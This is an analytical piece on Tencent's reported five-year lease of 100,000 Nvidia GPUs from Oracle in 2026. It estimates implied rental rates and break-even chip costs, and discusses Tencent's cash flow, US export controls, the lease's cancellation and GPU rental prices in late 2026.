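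| Yardstick | Price per hour | Tencent's discount |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's list price, H200 | $10.00 | 84% |
| Median advertised on-demand price, H100, October 2026 | $3.53 | 55% |
| Downing's implied rent, H100 | $2.80 | 43% |
| One-year contract, H100, April 2026 | $2.40 | 33% |
| One-year contract, H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | 6% |

The $10 list price comes from Oracle's announcement of its H200 service, which gave the same price for the H100. A customer ordering 100,000 chips presumably pays far less.

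### Why a five-year lease costs less per hour

If an on-demand provider charges $2.80 an hour for an H100 that sits idle 30% of the time, it collects an average of $1.96 an hour, whereas a bulk customer pays for every hour. SemiAnalysis notes that bulk leasing also saves the provider money on sales staff, since one large lease can replace dozens of small ones.

Idle time mattered less than usual in 2026. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on Oracle's September earnings call, gives the company's GPU utilisation as 97.9% between June and August. But the Tencent lease would have run until about 2031, and nobody knew whether the shortage would last that long.

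Expected future rents probably matter more. The midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract fell by about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. Suppose that in March 2026, when the price was $2.35, a customer expected it to go back to falling by 20% a year. Renting one year at a time would then cost $2.35, $1.88, $1.50, $1.20 and $0.96, an average of $1.58, so a five-year H100 lease at $1.60 would have been a fair price with no discount.

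Whether Tencent's price was high or low depends heavily on how fast rents were expected to fall. If they fell by only 10% a year, the average would be $1.92, and Tencent's rate would be 17% below it. If they fell by 30% a year, the average would be $1.30, and Tencent's rate would be above it.

By March there was a decent case for the slower decline. SemiAnalysis thought rents were more likely to rise than fall, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts for four years. Providers could also refuse discounts on longer contracts, and in April some long contracts cost more than on-demand rental. So $1.60 for an H100 was probably a good price for Tencent, though far less than 43% below the market.

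The size of the deal may also have lowered Tencent's price. Oracle and other cloud companies offered big discounts to win the largest AI deals, according to internal documents described by Sun (2025). Oracle had lost nearly $100 million in one quarter on renting out Blackwell chips, while its older GPUs helped its margins. The documents date from 2025, when customers had more choice, and early losses on new chips can come from machines that aren't yet earning rent. Even so, the documents make it harder to assume that Oracle would never sign a lease that lost money.

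### What the upfront payment was worth

Tencent agreed to pay about 30% upfront, which makes the lease more expensive than $1.60 suggests. Money paid in 2026 could otherwise earn a return, or save Oracle from borrowing. If the other 70% came in equal sums at the end of each year, the adjustment works like this:

1. Tencent pays $2.1 billion at the start and $980 million at the end of each of the five years.
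2. At a discount rate of 10%, these payments are worth $5.82 billion at the start of the lease.
3. Five equal year-end payments of $1.53 billion would be worth the same. They add up to $7.67 billion, or $1.75 per GPU-hour.

A discount rate of 6% gives $1.69 and one of 15% gives $1.83, so the choice of rate changes the result less than the rounding in the original figures does.

The $1.75 is the right number to compare with a rent that customers pay as they go, but other bulk leases usually include some prepayment too. SemiAnalysis found that prepayments above 20% used to be unusual in contracts of four years or more. Tencent's terms are equivalent to about $1.65 on a lease with 20% paid upfront.

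### Which chips could the rent pay for?

Oracle would have needed the rent to cover the cost of the chips, so the price roughly indicates which chips they were. Tencent pays for all 8,760 hours in a year, so the break-even formula doesn't need to account for idle time. If running a chip costs 40 cents an hour, the $1.60 rent leaves $1.20, or about $10,500 a year. Over five years, with financing at 10%, that recovers an installed cost of about $40,000. Including the upfront payment raises this to about $45,000.

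The next table compares those sums with 2026 chip costs. The Hopper and B200 costs are midpoints of the server prices given earlier, and the GB300 cost includes installation. The rates in the third column are for a five-year lease with 30% paid upfront.

| Chip | Cost per chip | Rate that breaks even | Resale value needed after five years at $1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $35,500 | $1.34 | none |
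| H200 | $46,000 | $1.63 | $2,000 |
| B200 | $56,000 | $1.90 | $18,000 |
| GB300 | $79,000 | $2.54 | $55,000 |

The rate fits the H200 almost exactly, though this is partly luck, because Oracle may pay less than the quoted server prices and also has to buy networking. The B200 wouldn't fit even with cheaper financing, since at 6% it would still need $1.82 an hour.

SemiAnalysis estimates that bulk leases usually return a percentage in the teens. On Tencent's terms, Oracle would have earned 15% a year if each chip cost about $42,000, which is between the prices of an H100 and an H200.

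The chips could still be B200s, because Oracle would still own them in 2031. If it could then rent them out for two more years at the same $1.60, it would break even. Oracle had some reason to expect that. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said on the September call that Oracle had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired that quarter at 20% above the old price, and that most of those GPUs were at least four years old. This is Oracle's own claim to investors, made in an unusually tight market and without dollar prices. Still, a manager who expected similar renewals would willingly accept a lower rent for the first five years.

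Tencent's price for the GB300 is much harder to justify. Oracle would have to keep renting the chip out at the same price for nearly eight years after the lease ended. Even with the most favourable rounding, the price is $1.90, well below the $2.54 Oracle needs.

Oracle is unlikely to have had 100,000 spare GPUs in Southeast Asia, since 97.9% of its GPUs were rented out. If it did supply chips it already owned, their purchase price would matter less.

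Some of Oracle's customers pay low rates because they bring their own chips, so their rent covers little more than the building, power and operation. Oracle's contracts in the first half of 2026 often worked this way. Tencent almost certainly didn't bring its own chips, since US rules stopped it from buying the most advanced ones.

### Tencent's lease with Datasection

The best comparison would be with other five-year bulk leases, but outsiders can rarely work out their rates, because companies tend to announce the total price without the number of chips or the length of the lease. The closest case is Tencent's contracts with Datasection, worth at least $1.2 billion, for a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips, which Wccftech identified as B200s.

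The length of the contracts isn't public, but the other figures give a minimum price. If Tencent had rented all 15,000 chips for five years, the rate would have been $1.83 an hour per chip. If it had rented them for three years, the rate would have been $3.04. Tencent got only some of the chips, so the true rate was higher. If it had rented half of them for five years, for example, the rate would have been $3.65.

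So unless those contracts lasted longer than five years, Datasection was getting at least 14% more per chip than Oracle, and probably a lot more. Datasection had signed them by December 2025, before the B200's price surge in the spring. This is moderate evidence that Oracle was supplying something cheaper than a B200.

The Datasection comparison could mislead in a few ways. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, and a much smaller order gets a smaller discount. The title of MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) also mentions a second site, in Sydney. If part of the $1.2 billion paid for chips there, the chip count is too low and the minimum no longer holds.

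### Did Tencent sign before prices rose?

If Tencent signed the lease early, that would help to explain a low price. Its second-quarter accounts offer a clue about when it signed. *腾讯Q2营收同比增长11%超预期* (万, 2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus 13.8 billion yuan, but would have been 37.6 billion without prepayments for AI computing. The prepayments therefore came to 51.4 billion yuan, or about $7.7 billion.

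Oracle's $2.1 billion would fit easily into that total, which supports the view that Tencent had signed by the end of June. It would be only about a quarter of the total, so other suppliers received most of the money. The accounts can't show whether Tencent signed in January or June.

For H100s, the signing date doesn't explain much. Most of the winter increase in one-year contract prices was over by March, and the $1.58 estimate above already uses the March price. If the lease was signed in January, $1.60 would look expensive, because the midpoint was then about $1.78, which averages only $1.19 over five years if rents fall by 20% a year.

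If the chips were B200s, timing is probably the best explanation for the low rate. The B200 spot price on Ornn's index more than doubled between early March and late April. Oracle and Tencent must have negotiated such a large lease for some time, so they could have settled the price before the surge and signed afterwards.

### What if the chips arrived in stages?

If a single five-year term covered every batch, late deliveries would raise the rate as follows:

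| Average share of chips running in the first year | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| All | $1.60 |
| Half | $1.78 |
| A quarter | $1.88 |
| None | $2.00 |

The price would also be $2.00 if the chips came online evenly over two years, because Tencent would lose the equivalent of one full year of use. If half the fleet ran in the first year and the prepayment is counted, Tencent was paying just under $2.00.

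Tencent's order likely involves some delivery in stages. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers worldwide between June and August, including 131,000 to its Abilene site. The total capacity was almost three times what it had delivered from March to May. Tencent's order was therefore about as large as everything Oracle delivered in that earlier quarter, and it was spread over several data centres.

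However, Oracle and Tencent may have given each batch its own five-year term. The rate would then stay at $1.60 no matter how slowly the chips arrived. Large leases could reasonably be written either way, so staged delivery might add 20 or 30 cents to the rate, or nothing.

### Did Oracle sell cheaply because it needed cash?

Oracle certainly needed money. It was spending far more on data centres than its business brought in:

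- In March, Fortune (2026) put its free cash flow over the previous twelve months at minus $24.7 billion. Three quarters earlier, it had been about zero.
- Oracle (2026) reported minus $23.7 billion for the fiscal year that ended in May.
- From June to August, free cash flow was minus $5 billion, even though Oracle's operations brought in a record $23 billion.

Customers' prepayments had become an important source of funds for Oracle. Its capital spending from June to August was $28.45 billion, but only $17.97 billion after prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The difference is about $10.5 billion, five times what Tencent was due to pay upfront.

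Raising money also became more expensive for Oracle. Dina noted that Oracle's shares had already fallen 29.5% in 2026 when the FT reported the lease. On 2 November, Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below their last closing price in October, and issued bonds paying 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

A company in this position might well offer a discount to a customer who pays early, but only up to what the early cash is worth to it. Borrowing the money instead at 8.65%, the highest rate in Oracle's November bond sale, would have cost Oracle about 13 cents more per GPU-hour. If Oracle valued the cash as highly as a 15% return, the figure would be 24 cents.

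The upfront payment could explain the whole gap between $1.60 and $2.80 only if Oracle valued the cash as though it were paying interest of about 64% a year, and Oracle didn't need cash nearly that badly.

The timing also fits this theory poorly. Tencent probably signed at least four months before the November bond sale. Investors were still fairly enthusiastic about Oracle during the likely signing period, and its shares rose nearly 10% in after-hours trading on its March results.

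Oracle didn't need Tencent's business either. It had $638 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of May, and Tencent's $7 billion would be about 1% of that. Most of the increase in those contracts over the previous two quarters came from customers who had paid for the GPUs in advance or supplied their own. Oracle signed another $30 billion of AI contracts over the summer without having to raise more capital for them.

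So Oracle's finances may explain why it wanted 30% upfront. They may also have lowered the rate by perhaps 10 or 20 cents, but there is little sign of a forced sale.

### How far does "despite climbing prices" hold up?

AI chip prices were rising when Tencent signed, yet its rate was below almost every published rent. The phrase in Downing's headline is accurate in that limited sense. It is misleading if readers take it to mean that Tencent avoided an increase that other five-year customers were paying.

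Short-term rents can rise much faster than five-year rates. Between May and November, the price of a one-year B200 contract rose 22%, but the implied rent for the second year rose only about 6%. If expected rents for the third, fourth and fifth years also rose 6%, a five-year rate should have risen about 9%. A company that signed a five-year lease during a rental boom could therefore pay close to the old price without getting a special deal.

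Whether the price was high or low depends mostly on which chip Tencent leased. At $1.60, Tencent would have paid 19% more than Oracle's break-even rate for a new H100, about the break-even rate for an H200, and 16% less than the break-even rate for a B200. The price and the Datasection contracts both suggest that the chips were Hoppers (H100s or H200s). But Tencent's executives wanted the computing power first for training larger models, and a company planning to do that until 2031 would normally want Blackwells, such as the B200.

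If the chips were B200s, whether Tencent got a low price depends on the delivery schedule. If half the fleet was running in the first year, Tencent's rate would be $1.78 and most of the apparent bargain would disappear.

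## What does Tencent's willingness to pay say about demand for compute?

Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle, which shows that it valued them at at least about $7 billion. This is weak evidence about overall demand for computing power, because the rent was low and US rules limited where Tencent could get it. Tencent's total spending is stronger evidence. Between April and September 2026, it paid suppliers about $20 billion in advance for computing, roughly ten times the upfront payment due to Oracle.

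### What a purchase can prove

A buyer's willingness to pay is the most it would pay, and a purchase shows only that this maximum is at least the price paid. Suppose three companies would pay up to $1.70, $3.00 and $8.00 per GPU-hour. If a cloud company offers each of them chips at $1.60, all three sign, and their contracts look identical.

The contracts also don't show who would stay if the rent rose. At $2.00 one of the three companies drops out, and at $3.50 only one is left. If all three were instead willing to pay up to $8.00, none would drop out at either price. Someone who has only seen deals at $1.60 can't tell these two markets apart, so one cheap lease is a poor test of whether companies would keep renting at high prices.

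The most Tencent would have paid Oracle also depended on what other suppliers could offer. A company won't pay $3.00 for a chip it can rent elsewhere for $2.00, however much it expects to earn from the chip.

Tencent's contracts with Datasection probably raise the lower limit slightly, to at least $1.83 an hour, but only for Blackwell chips.

Tencent could easily have afforded a higher rent. At $1.4 billion a year, the Oracle lease would have cost it just over 1% of its revenue. But the lease doesn't show whether Tencent would have paid more.

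### What Tencent gave up

Tencent's capital spending was 52.8 billion yuan ($7.8 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, up 176% from a year earlier, according to Tencent (2026). In the third quarter it was 81.4 billion yuan, up 527%, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter and then fell much further. The company attributed the second-quarter deficit to AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing.

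| Billion yuan | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | 58.5 | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without computing prepayments | not given | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Implied computing prepayments | not given | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Net cash at the end of the quarter | 102.4 | 58.2 | −13.7 |

Tencent's prepayments for compute come on top of its capital spending, so capital spending alone leaves out a large part of the bill. Tencent deducts the prepayments from its operating cash flow. 韦 (2026) reports in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* that operating cash flow was only 2.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, while Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capital spending, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion on leases. Without the prepayments, operating cash flow would have been about 88.6 billion.

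Prepayments and capital spending payments totaled 151 billion yuan in the third quarter, or 73% of revenue. Some of the capital spending was for offices, land and other things unrelated to AI, but most of the money clearly went to computing.

Tencent cut share buybacks to pay for compute, spending about HK$7 billion on them in the third quarter, down from HK$16.9 billion in the second. Its borrowings rose 27% in three months, to 380.1 billion yuan, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's earnings call. Shareholders weren't happy about the spending. The shares had already fallen more than 5% on the morning after the second-quarter results.

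Several of these figures look more dramatic than they are:

- The 527% growth starts from a low base. Tencent spent less than it had planned in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Compared with the second quarter of 2025, when Tencent spent 19.1 billion yuan, the increase would be 326%.
- Net cash fell by 88.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, but 41.6 billion went on the annual dividend, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026).
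- The FT called the second quarter's negative cash flow the first in more than a decade, while Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) called it the first since 2019. The two may define free cash flow differently. It was rare either way.

Even so, Tencent, a profitable company, went from a large cash pile to net debt within six months, mainly to get computing power. That is good evidence that it wanted computing power badly, but it doesn't show how much of the increase in spending was due to prices. A company that doubles its spending may be buying twice as many chips at the old price, or 60% more chips at a price 25% higher. Tencent doesn't publish the number of chips it buys or rents, so outsiders can't separate the effect of price from that of quantity.

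### Buying at prices that Tencent expected to fall

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that equipment prices were high in 2026, would stay high in 2027 and should fall substantially in 2028. The company still planned to keep its spending near the peak through 2027 rather than wait for the lower prices it expected.

This is better evidence of willingness to pay than the Oracle lease is. If a chip costs $50,000 now and will cost $30,000 in two years, a company that buys now must expect those two years of use to be worth more than $20,000, or $1.14 an hour. The figure would be higher if it accounted for interest and for a chip bought later being newer. These chip prices are illustrative, since Lau didn't say how far he expected prices to fall.

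Lau also had a reason to sound optimistic about 2028, because he was speaking to investors who worried about the spending. He added that computing efficiency was doubling every year, so the same machines would produce more later. Both remarks suggested that the heavy spending was temporary.

Lau's forecast makes the length of the Oracle lease look odd. A five-year lease from 2026 fixes the rent until about 2031, well into the years when he expected cheaper equipment. Tencent may have accepted this because the rent was already low enough to allow for a fall in equipment prices, or because Oracle wasn't offering a shorter lease on that scale.

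### Train first, rent out later

Tencent's executives planned to use the computing capacity in three stages, according to Dina. The company would first train larger versions of Hunyuan (also called Hy), its family of AI models, and then run those models for users. Later, Tencent Cloud could rent the capacity to other companies.

The last stage is the basis for Lau's claim that the spending has "clear downside protection". On the August earnings call he said that in the worst case, which he didn't expect, Tencent could rent out the infrastructure and recover its costs. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Tencent could get a "decent return in an immediate timeframe" by renting out all of its computing, but expected to earn more in the long run from its own models (The Next Web, *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*).

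Mitchell's claim is plausible at 2026 rents. If the Oracle chips were H100s and Tencent rented them out 90% of the time at October's transaction price of $2.74, it would collect about $2.47 per chip per hour. After paying Oracle $1.60 of that, Tencent would have about $760 million a year left across all the chips for software, sales staff and profit.

However, the protection depends on rents staying reasonably high. Tencent would need $1.78 an hour to cover Oracle's rent, and would lose about $460 million a year if the market price fell to $1.20.

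The fallback works well if only Tencent's models disappoint, because other companies would still want to rent the chips. Lau's worst case leaves out a broad fall in demand for AI, which would make the fallback work much less well. Tencent would be competing for customers with every other company that had spare chips, and rents would probably fall below its costs.

Because Tencent might fall back on renting out its chips, its purchase reflects both its own needs and a bet on what others will pay. If many buyers reason as Lau did, each counts the others as future customers, and their combined orders overstate how much computing they need.

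Tencent had started to use this option by the third quarter. Its cloud revenue grew 35% from a year earlier, up from 21% in the second quarter, and 卫夕指北 attributes the growth to GPU rental, paid access to AI models and WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work. So Tencent was renting out chips while its executives talked about a shortage. Both can be true, since older or Chinese chips that are unsuitable for training a large model may still suit a cloud customer.

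WorkBuddy is the best sign that Tencent needed computing for its own products. More than 10 million people used it each day, consuming over 100 trillion tokens. Lau put its annualized revenue at more than $500 million, but that figure is extrapolated from a single week, around the time a new model launched and a free offer ended. It also includes money Tencent must pass on to the makers of other models.

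Even at face value, WorkBuddy's revenue would cover only about a third of the yearly cost of the Oracle lease. Tencent's new AI products reduced its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 10.5 billion in the second. Tencent was using money from games and advertising to pay for compute to meet the demand it expected.

### Paying for access

Export controls leave Chinese companies dependent on the few foreign clouds that are allowed and willing to rent them advanced chips, while most other companies can buy or rent from anyone. A Chinese company may therefore pay a premium for access on top of the price of the computing.

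Suppose a cloud company can rent a chip to any Western customer for $2.00 an hour, and a Chinese company would have to spend $3.50 to get the same work done on Chinese chips. If only one cloud company accepts Chinese tenants, it can charge them almost $3.50. About $1.50 of that is a premium for access, which no Western customer would pay. If several cloud companies compete for Chinese tenants, the rent falls back towards $2.00.

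A high rent in a deal like this would be poor evidence of high demand worldwide, because it could include a premium for access to chips. Tencent's rent was low, so there is no sign of a large premium. Oracle and other landlords may have been competing for Chinese tenants, whom US rules still allowed them to serve when Tencent signed. Tencent may also have accepted less favorable terms in exchange for access, such as using older chips or paying 30% upfront. Datasection's higher rate could include a premium, but it could just as well reflect the newer chips.

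The US government made access much scarcer in November. On the 16th, the day President Trump left for a trip to China, it issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule aimed at third-party data centres.

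Under the rule, overseas data centres may not freely supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to 卫夕指北. TPP (total processing performance) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's lease would have been more than 130 times the threshold, and further above it if the chips were Blackwells.

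A separate part of the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) mentions an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Oracle might well qualify, but the exception covers moving chips to those countries, so it probably wouldn't have allowed Oracle to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent.

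Oracle cancelled the lease less than two weeks before a rule that would very likely have blocked it or made it depend on a licence.

### Where else could Tencent get computing?

Tencent could buy the weaker Nvidia chips that both governments allow into China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all placed large orders for these chips, according to Stan. The orders suggest that the companies wanted more compute than they could rent abroad. They also suggest that the permitted chips are useful for some work, which would have limited how much Tencent would pay for better ones.

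Beijing and Guangdong's officials both preferred Chinese chips. Mitchell said in November that the chips could already run efficient models such as Hy4 flash well, and produced far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier. Lau agreed that Chinese suppliers could fully support running models, and expected all Chinese companies to rely on them eventually. Tencent has a stake in this outcome, since it backs the Chinese chipmaker Enflame.

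Training is harder to move. Lau said the new restrictions would affect it and that Tencent's next model might take longer. This fits the plan to use the Oracle chips for training first, because Tencent had the fewest alternatives for training.

Computing power was also scarce inside China, according to Stan, so Tencent probably couldn't have replaced 100,000 foreign chips quickly. Lau expected Chinese suppliers to catch up in the long run, which implies that they were still behind in November.

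Tencent could also rent from other foreign cloud companies. ByteDance did so before the rules tightened, and accounted for most of Nscale's 2025 sales. It presumably found renting in Europe easier than getting similar chips at home.

That option was shrinking even before the November rule. Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity, according to Stan. If sales are a fair guide to capacity use, a cloud company as dependent on one Chinese tenant as Nscale was in 2025 would probably exceed that limit. Lau said that advanced computing was now scarcer abroad, whether Tencent rented it or built its own data centres.

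Finally, Tencent could train less. The Next Web reported that Tencent had joined DeepSeek's first funding round and used DeepSeek's V4 model in its own products. According to Lau, WorkBuddy was the largest customer of almost every Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also matched the industry's leaders with far fewer resources. So Tencent could offer AI products without training the best model itself, which would have made sense if the rent was high enough.

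### Prices at Tencent's own cloud

Cloud prices in China also help show whether customers tolerate high prices. Tencent's cloud business raised its prices in 2026, according to The Next Web, and the company cited "a more favourable pricing environment" (favourable to sellers) as one reason for its second-quarter growth.

Customers didn't leave in large numbers. Cloud revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the second, and Mitchell said in November that he hadn't yet seen the chip restrictions hurt the cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). If customers were very sensitive to price, they would have used much less after a price increase, and revenue growth should have slowed.

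This is moderate evidence of strong demand in China. Tencent didn't give the size of its price increases, and its cloud sells many services besides AI chips. Revenue also grew because Tencent assigned more chips to outside customers, which it could have done at any price. Chinese customers face the same export controls as Tencent, so they may tolerate high prices partly because they lack alternatives.

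### Four ways to read the lease

People who heard that Tencent had committed $7 billion could draw several conclusions from it:

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand that tolerates high prices | Tencent kept spending more while expecting prices to fall later; its cloud raised prices and grew faster | The Oracle rent was low; Tencent's AI products were losing money |
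| A shortage special to Chinese companies | Lack of chips held back Tencent's spending in 2025; new rules may delay its next model | The rent included no visible premium for access |
| A hedge against tighter rules | Tencent reserved five years of capacity while it was still legal | The new rules also cover computing abroad; paying upfront put more money at risk |
| A bargain | The implied rate was below most published rents | The rate was about normal for a five-year lease on Hopper chips |

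A hedge against new export controls is the least convincing explanation for the lease. A company that fears such controls should want to own its chips or use Chinese ones, since the US government can't easily take either away. A lease from an American company is among the easiest arrangements for the US government to stop. Tencent may have hoped that any new rule would exempt existing contracts, as sometimes happens, but there is no evidence that it planned on this.

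If Oracle was supplying Blackwells, the bargain price may have persuaded Tencent to lease more than it needed, which would make the lease weak evidence of demand. But price alone can't explain Tencent's behaviour, because it prepaid other suppliers about $18 billion in the same six months, and some of those contracts probably had much less generous terms.

There is good evidence for both strong demand and a shortage specific to China, and the two are compatible. Tencent needed computing power because more people were using its AI products and it wanted to catch up with its rivals' models. It leased that power in Southeast Asia because of the export controls. Without them, Tencent might have bought a similar number of chips for its data centres in China. Demand in the overseas rental market would then have been lower, but Nvidia would still have had to supply about as many chips in total.

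Tencent's response to losing the Oracle chips helps distinguish the two readings. If it were simply a customer willing to pay high prices, it should have gone to another landlord and paid more, whereas paying more wouldn't help much if Chinese companies faced a special shortage. In November, Lau talked about a delayed model and Chinese chips rather than more expensive replacements, which favours the shortage reading. However, he spoke only two weeks after the cancellation and two days after the new rule, when Tencent had hardly had time to find replacements.

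### What the cancellation can show

Oracle reportedly ended the lease because of US officials' concerns, not price, so the cancellation is not evidence that demand was falling. It would suggest a weaker market if Tencent had left because it could rent chips for less, or a stronger one if Oracle had ended the lease to charge another customer more.

Oracle may not have minded losing the lease. Rents had risen since the likely signing date, so it could hope to rent the same chips out for more than $1.60. That might have made it less willing to argue with the government, but nothing in the reporting suggests this was the reason.

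The cancellation could lower rents outside China even though Tencent wanted as much computing as before. Oracle has 100,000 chips, or orders for them, to offer other customers, while Tencent may not be allowed to bid for replacements. A rental index would show this as a weaker market. Inside China, the cancellation should raise rents as Tencent and other companies turn to permitted Nvidia chips and Chinese ones.

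Tencent's accounts also suggest that few of the Oracle chips were running by the end of June. Under international accounting rules, a company normally adds a lease to its balance sheet when the supplier makes the equipment available. The Oracle lease would have added more than 40 billion yuan, but Tencent's leased assets rose only from 17.4 billion yuan in December to 17.7 billion in June. But the contract may have counted as a cloud service, which wouldn't appear among leased assets.

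Tencent may be getting back some of the money it prepaid for computing. 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent had exited some of its prepaid computing contracts, and Mitchell expected prepayments to fall and even reverse in some quarters. Neither names Oracle, and Mitchell attributed the fall to long-term contracts Tencent had already signed. A refund from Oracle would be about 14 billion yuan, enough to noticeably improve one quarter's cash flow without any change in Tencent's demand for computing.

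## Did unsold servers in late November 2026 mean the shortage was ending?

The shortage was easing in late November, but it hadn't ended. On Ornn's index, renting a B200 still cost nearly four times as much as in early March. Rents on multi-year contracts seem to have dropped more than short-term rents. US restrictions on Chinese customers probably caused part of that drop, and the large number of new chips due in 2027 probably caused much of the rest.

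### The report of 30 November

On 30 November, The Information described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the market for Nvidia's chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to the summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The article attributed this to new US export controls, which had created a short-term surplus in the American market, and to weaker demand from AI companies, because financing had become expensive and data centres were late.

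The size of the drop is uncertain. Eugene Cheah, who runs the model-hosting company Featherless AI, had just leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% over November. All of these figures could be right, since a few desperate sellers can cut their prices by 40% while the average contract price falls only 10%. The 10% figure is probably the best estimate for the whole market, because the 30% to 40% drop applies only to some chips and Cheah is a single customer.

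Expensive financing and late data centres explain the unsold servers better than they explain the falling rents. A company that can't borrow, or has no building with enough power, stops buying servers, and the seller's stock piles up. But a server in a warehouse doesn't compete with the chips that customers can rent today, so rents on running chips should hold steady or rise. Since rents fell, customers must have wanted fewer chips, had more running chips to choose from, or expected one of those changes during the contract.

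### SpaceX's price cut

The two best-known examples of the cooling market both involve SpaceX and come from a report that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients on 24 November. The fullest public account is *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026), an article that SpaceX资讯 reposted on a Chinese stock forum. Other coverage, such as 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), relied on the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm the examples.

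SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from between $15 and $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, a drop of 20% to 35%. The new price was about what Anthropic, Google and other large customers were already paying, so the premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce had almost disappeared.

SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices early. Most of its leases are short, and it was due to install many of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027, so it risked being left with idle Blackwells.

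Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, confirmed the cut but said that while deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, some of the tightly connected clusters that customers need to train large models were getting much more expensive. SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

Musk's account is consistent with SemiAnalysis'. Suppose small deployments make up 20% of SpaceX's chips and their rent falls from $15.00 to $11.00, while rent on the other 80% rises from $10.50 to $12.00. The average rises from $11.40 to $11.80. But this average is a poor measure of the market, because it also rises when SpaceX rents out more new chips and fewer old ones. Musk also had a reason to reassure SpaceX's shareholders.

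### Did Anthropic need less computing?

The 50,000 H200s that headlines described Anthropic as "handing back" weren't among November's unsold servers, although the headlines suggest the chips were already idle. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on the cluster, and SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour, but only from early 2027.

The $5 price was 23% below that week's H200 price of $6.53 on Ornn's index. The new lease would start in 2027, so the low price partly reflects what SpaceX expected H200 rents to be by then.

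None of the accounts gives Anthropic's reason, but it was probably moving to other chips rather than cutting back. At $5 an hour per chip, the whole cluster would cost about $2.2 billion a year. That is only 3% of what Anthropic had already committed to pay, mostly for computing, in the twelve months from the end of September. Those commitments were well above its current computing costs, so it was planning for much more computing even without the H200s.

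The H200 was also poor value for any customer who could get something newer. The B200 cost $9.07 on Ornn's index, about 1.8 times as much as an H200 at $5, and it probably does more than 1.8 times as much work on large models.

This evidence shows what Anthropic planned to spend, not how many chips its users needed in November. If demand had been lower than Anthropic expected, an expiring lease on old chips would have been the easiest one to drop. DoNews' *SpaceX下调AI算力租赁价，Anthropic续约为悬念* (2026) reports Musk's remark that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of computing, but an AI model wrote the item. The item also puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month, which is hard to reconcile with the $5.03 billion that SpaceX's filing lists for the whole third quarter.

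### Did Chinese customers' lost leases release chips?

Nvidia began limiting its cloud partners' Chinese business before the US government issued its rule. On 3 November the FT reported that Nvidia had told the partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of their capacity. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the limit as a share of revenue instead. A cloud company that rents 45% of its chips to Chinese customers, and charges them 30% more per chip than its other customers, would be under the limit by capacity but over it by revenue.

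A cap like this releases few chips by itself, because it affects only companies above it. A neocloud that rents 60% of its 10,000 chips to Chinese tenants would have to find new customers for 1,100.

The restrictions became much tighter later in the month. The US rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. A week later, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report summarised in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia also told partners in Southeast Asia that it was pausing shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

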